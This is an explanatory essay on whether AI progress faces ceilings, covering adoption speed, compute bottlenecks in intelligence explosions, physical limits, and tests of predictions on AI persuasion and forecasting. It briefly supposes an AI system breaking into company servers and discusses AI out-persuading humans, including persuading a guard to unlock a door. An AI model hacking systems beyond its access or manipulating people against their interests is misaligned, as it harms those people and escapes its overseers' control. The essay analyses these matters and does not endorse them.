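Even a finished invention takes time to reach the people who could use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy. They find limits on the speed of three stages: developing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and adopting the products.

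"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its model for adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electric motors. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The paper also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, so it is better evidence of the gap between trying a tool and relying on it than of current AI use.

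Their argument about products concerns experiments. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Laboratory tests can also mislead. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

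*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, asks whether anyone can develop AGI "in an Ivory Tower". If a system can become superhuman at medicine or management only by practising in thousands of hospitals and companies, slow adoption limits its abilities as well as its benefits. But slow adoption only postpones the benefits if the system can learn most of what it needs from simulations and existing records.

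The essay does not claim to set a ceiling on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review, notes that they leave superintelligence out of their picture of how people and AI will divide work. They describe their account as a median outcome and say they do not know what comes after it.

Slow adoption limits only plans that depend on people adopting something. Edison's customers had to rebuild working factories, but a new company can design its factory around the technology from the start. A system that breaks into a company's servers does not have to wait for the staff to change their habits.

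### Can thought replace computing power?

In an intelligence explosion, where AI systems build better AI systems, the likeliest bottleneck is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, which rises with A once AI does the research. θ is a constant, φ describes whether new ideas become easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. F combines K and L with an elasticity σ, as in the weak-link formula.

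If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, unlimited labour cannot push F above a ceiling. Growth then explodes only if φ is greater than 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they think possible.

They estimated σ from 27 data points, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper compared with salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which implies that thought substitutes easily for computing. They then repeated the estimate, replacing computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Those experiments became more expensive because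 the models grew faster than chip prices fell. This time σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thought can replace a missing experiment.

Data from the same companies and years therefore imply either an unlimited process or a strict ceiling, depending on what counts as the input, and they cannot show which is right. To fill a gap in the data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

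The research group Epoch, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that inputs often substitute poorly in the rest of the economy, but concedes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects that σ describes what inputs produce within one period, whereas an explosion depends on how gains build up over many periods. In a forum comment, Whitfill added that σ might fall over time, so that growth would take off for a while and then fizzle out.

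Another approach is to estimate r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. A summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that allowing for scarce computing power cuts r to about a third, which brings it below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says r would be lower without rapid growth in computing power, but adds that counting researchers may understate AI's contribution, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not equal one genius.

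Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. They stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising, so it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

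A bottleneck can also shrink without disappearing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that people will always have to do some part of AI research, but that this part gets smaller as the technology improves. Under Amdahl's law, if the human share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times.

### The shortest possible cycle

Some models of AI improving AI predict infinite capability by a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this result depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Infinite capability in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The gains from the rounds must also add up to infinity.

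In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and only one more fits into the four years, so computers end up 64 times faster instead of infinitely faster. More generally, if every round takes at least a time T, at most t/T rounds can finish within a time t, so the total gain is finite if each round's gain is finite.

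Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. A new chip-making technology can take decades, and a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but doing only that will probably soon stop producing improvements.

This bound rules out little except infinity. In the example, computers would still become another 4,096 times faster in the fifth year. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential even with a fixed generation time, if each round brings a large enough gain. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

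He also lists ceilings that might stop the process before it reaches the limits of physics:

- Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot forecast every chaotic system.
- The resources within reach are finite, and spreading beyond the solar system is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
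- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it early.

Ord does not estimate how high any of these ceilings is. His list is mainly a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion must end in a perfectly rational or all-knowing system. An explosion might stop well short of that, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

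### How much room is left

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate how far AI is from effective physical limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The paper measures this distance in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

| Source of improvement | Room left |
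|---|---:|
| Software | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 10^5 times |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | A further 10^9 times |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 10^23, and including the Sun gives 10^32.

The software figure comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning requires about 10^24 operations, and guessed that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would require 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, software could improve by a factor of 10^5 by matching the brain's efficiency. Better teaching and better algorithms than the brain's might add a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10, which gives a total of 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the figure at about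 10^13, and Davidson and Houlden allow for 10^6 to 10^16 after AI has taken over AI research.

The chip figure is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Forethought assumes that each operation erases ten bits, which permits about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with 10^13 today. The present kind of chip could improve only about 200-fold. Reaching the limit would need new technology, and reversible computing could exceed it.

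Forethought calls this a rough note and says the software and chip limits might be higher, so these are estimates of the ceilings, not proven upper bounds. They also measure an input, effective compute. A system with 10^12 times more of it would not cure diseases 10^12 times faster if it had to wait for the same trials. The estimates also leave out laws, costs and construction times. Collecting all the Sun's energy may be possible eventually, but we cannot tell from the factor of 10^9 whether building the collectors would take decades or millennia.

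## How earlier claims about ceilings have fared

Many past claims that an achievement was impossible, or would arrive soon, are now old enough to check. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases of experts wrongly calling something impossible and sorted their mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, nobody has yet discovered a fact that would change the answer.

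### Wrong in both directions

In 1926, the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. Lifting one gram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He reasoned that an explosive with too little energy to lift itself could hardly lift anything else. His figures were right, but the limit he derived applied only if the fuel had to make the whole journey. A rocket burns most of its fuel early in the flight and leaves the exhaust behind, so many tonnes of fuel can carry a small payload to the Moon. Rocket pioneers already understood this when Bickerton was writing, and in 1959 a Soviet probe escaped the Earth's gravity.

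In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might measure the distances and movements of the stars but could never learn what they were made of. He was wrong because he did not know that each chemical element absorbs and gives off light at its own wavelengths. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked this out around 1859, and astronomers could then identify elements in the Sun from its light.

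Optimists have been wrong too. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI hoped to make significant progress with a "2-month, 10-man" effort, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within 20 years, but there was still no fusion power station in 2025.

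A single success refutes a claim that something is impossible. When a predicted achievement doesn't arrive on time, the forecast was wrong about the date, but the achievement may still come later, as it did in chess.

These examples don't show how often experts are wrong, because Clarke was looking for failures. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. It has been right for 250 years, but no single event proved it right. A book of 50 mistaken claims of impossibility would be the same whether experts had made 100 such claims and been wrong half the time, or made 10,000 and been wrong once in 200. Measuring an error rate requires recording the claims before the outcomes are known and then checking all of them.

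### Two predictions about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in 2025 that researchers have since been able to test, at least in part. They thought that in many fields most of the remaining error is "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events, and that people are already close to the limit it sets. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

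They accepted that machines are much faster than people, which is why people cannot compete at chess, but thought speed did not matter in most areas. They also admitted that their predictions were not quite precise, because they had not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

### Persuasion

The best test of the second prediction is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

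The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
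| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

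The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when it was held to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the change in opinion, more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

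This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the best people matched the AI when both worked at the same pace. But a ceiling on what AI can do has to allow for its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated speed as unimportant in most areas and so, like Bickerton, left out an option that was actually available.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

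Even so, nobody has fully tested the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy. Giving away part of £1 costs them a little, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that a similar test with £20 proved little, because people often give to charity willingly. A much better test would be to persuade someone to hand over her savings, or a guard to unlock a door, but it would be hard to run ethically.

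The experiments are strong evidence against the reason behind the prediction. If trained people had been close to the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have beaten them by several points. This applies only to text conversations between strangers, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, experienced salespeople, or persuaders whom the listener already trusts. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

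### Forecasting

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. At the time, superforecasters were still ahead of AI on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

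In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters in the comparison had worked largely alone and had rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually work in teams.

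Good Judgment also suspected that some AI systems were copying market prices. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any entrant had done better than those prices. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, none had, not even the superforecasters. These questions are therefore a poor way to compare the forecasters' own skill with that of the AI systems.

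The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer test of the original prediction. Its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions about events that have not yet happened. A negative score means that the AI team did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Season | AI team's score per question against the professionals |
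|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

AI has also won an open forecasting competition, the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes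 such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

The prediction had not failed by December 2026, because a tie is not a meaningful lead. But AI may explain some of the professionals' success. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professionals use language models too, and that in one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind people with simple tools, who would presumably do worse. Also, not all of the questions were geopolitical.

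A tie could mean that both sides are near the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI has reached the human level and will keep improving. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the prediction as a test case for this reason, and in July 2026 expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. A leveling off in AI scores would be good evidence of a ceiling near the human level, at least for short-term questions. Forecasts several years ahead will take much longer to judge.

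AI forecasts would be more useful than those of human superforecasters even if the two always remained equally accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. One company's AI produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, so a planner could use it to assess thousands of alternatives.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Predictions about AI's own progress come closer to giving an error rate, because forecasters give probabilities that can be scored later. Those predictions have mostly been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. On some tests, including a mathematics test, the scores were near the top of the range that AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible.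 By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Those on Metaculus gave it a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, which it won. Leading forecasters also gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, during 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this forecast among their failures.

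Simple extrapolation has done better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend on ForecastBench and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced likely parity four months before the central date.

But at least one extrapolation was too optimistic. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models could overtake the combined forecast of its users by April. In May they were close but still behind, though these models lacked the extra software that specialist forecasting companies add.

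One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 15% chance should happen about once in seven times. A long run of surprises is stronger evidence, but less strong than it would be if the questions were independent. Suppose forecasters give ten AI achievements a 5% chance each, and all ten happen. The chance of this is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, if the achievements are independent, but it could be as high as 5% if they all depend on whether one training method keeps working. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the underestimates may amount to one large mistake that affected many questions, and they expected future forecasts to be more accurate. Others thought that the usual method of starting from historical averages works badly for AI.

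The record is therefore a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will not reach a particular score soon. It is much weaker evidence about claims that something will never happen, because those have no date on which anyone can check them.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Someone who gives a very small probability, or says that something is impossible, may have made a mistake in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the event in question, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

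P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one in 100 chance of the disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^-6 × 0.999 + 10^-2 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5.

The risk is about eleven times what the report claimed, and roughly 90% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. More precise calculations in the report would therefore hardly change the total risk.

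A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal checked its papers as closely as leading journals do, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on them.

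An argument for a ceiling can fail in its theory, model, or calculations. Bickerton's theory of gravity and his arithmetic were good enough, but his model of a journey to the Moon was wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also used a faulty model, which left out a reaction. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed either error.

Because the claimed risk is already close to zero, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, but only slightly lower. If the report had claimed a 10% risk, the same allowance for error would barely change that figure.

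A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can make the extra risk very small, though never zero, because every argument might be flawed. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same one in 100 chance of disaster when both fail, the extra risk drops from 10^-5 to 10^-8, and the total returns to about one in a million. Two arguments that share a premise give much less protection, because a mistake in that premise can undermine both.

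For a capability ceiling, X is the event that a system exceeds it. If the argument for the ceiling would make this impossible, P(X | A) is zero, and the whole probability comes from the second term. That term also depends on how likely the system is to exceed the ceiling if the argument fails. The persuasion experiments undermined Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, but people may still be very hard to persuade when they have a lot to lose.

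### Present-day claims

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI. He argued that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, that it would need many more technical innovations, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough.

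These claims need different evidence. Not knowing how to do something is weak evidence that it is impossible, since nobody in Comte's day knew how to find out what stars were made of. It is better evidence that it won't happen soon, and the history of fusion and early AI supports Newport on that. His claim about larger models is the easiest to test, if he names a date and a task they will still fail at by then. But it would limit only one way of building a superintelligence, and the companies are also trying to have AI discover new methods.

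Newport dismisses that plan as a version of an idea people have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age does not make it wrong, just as the long history of failed flying machines did not make aeroplanes impossible. His stronger objection is that supporters describe the process without engaging with the technical details.

An essay in the magazine Persuasion gives a more general reason for doubt, that almost every process of improvement eventually reaches a limit. This is probably true of AI, but the argument does not establish how high the limit is. Chess programs must also stop improving at some point, and they are already far better than the best human players.

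A reader who finds Newport convincing can still use the formula. Suppose, for illustration, she thinks there is an 80% chance that his argument is sound, in which case nobody will build a superintelligence in the next ten years. If it is flawed, she thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody will. Her overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. She can think Newport is probably right and still want governments to prepare in case he is wrong.
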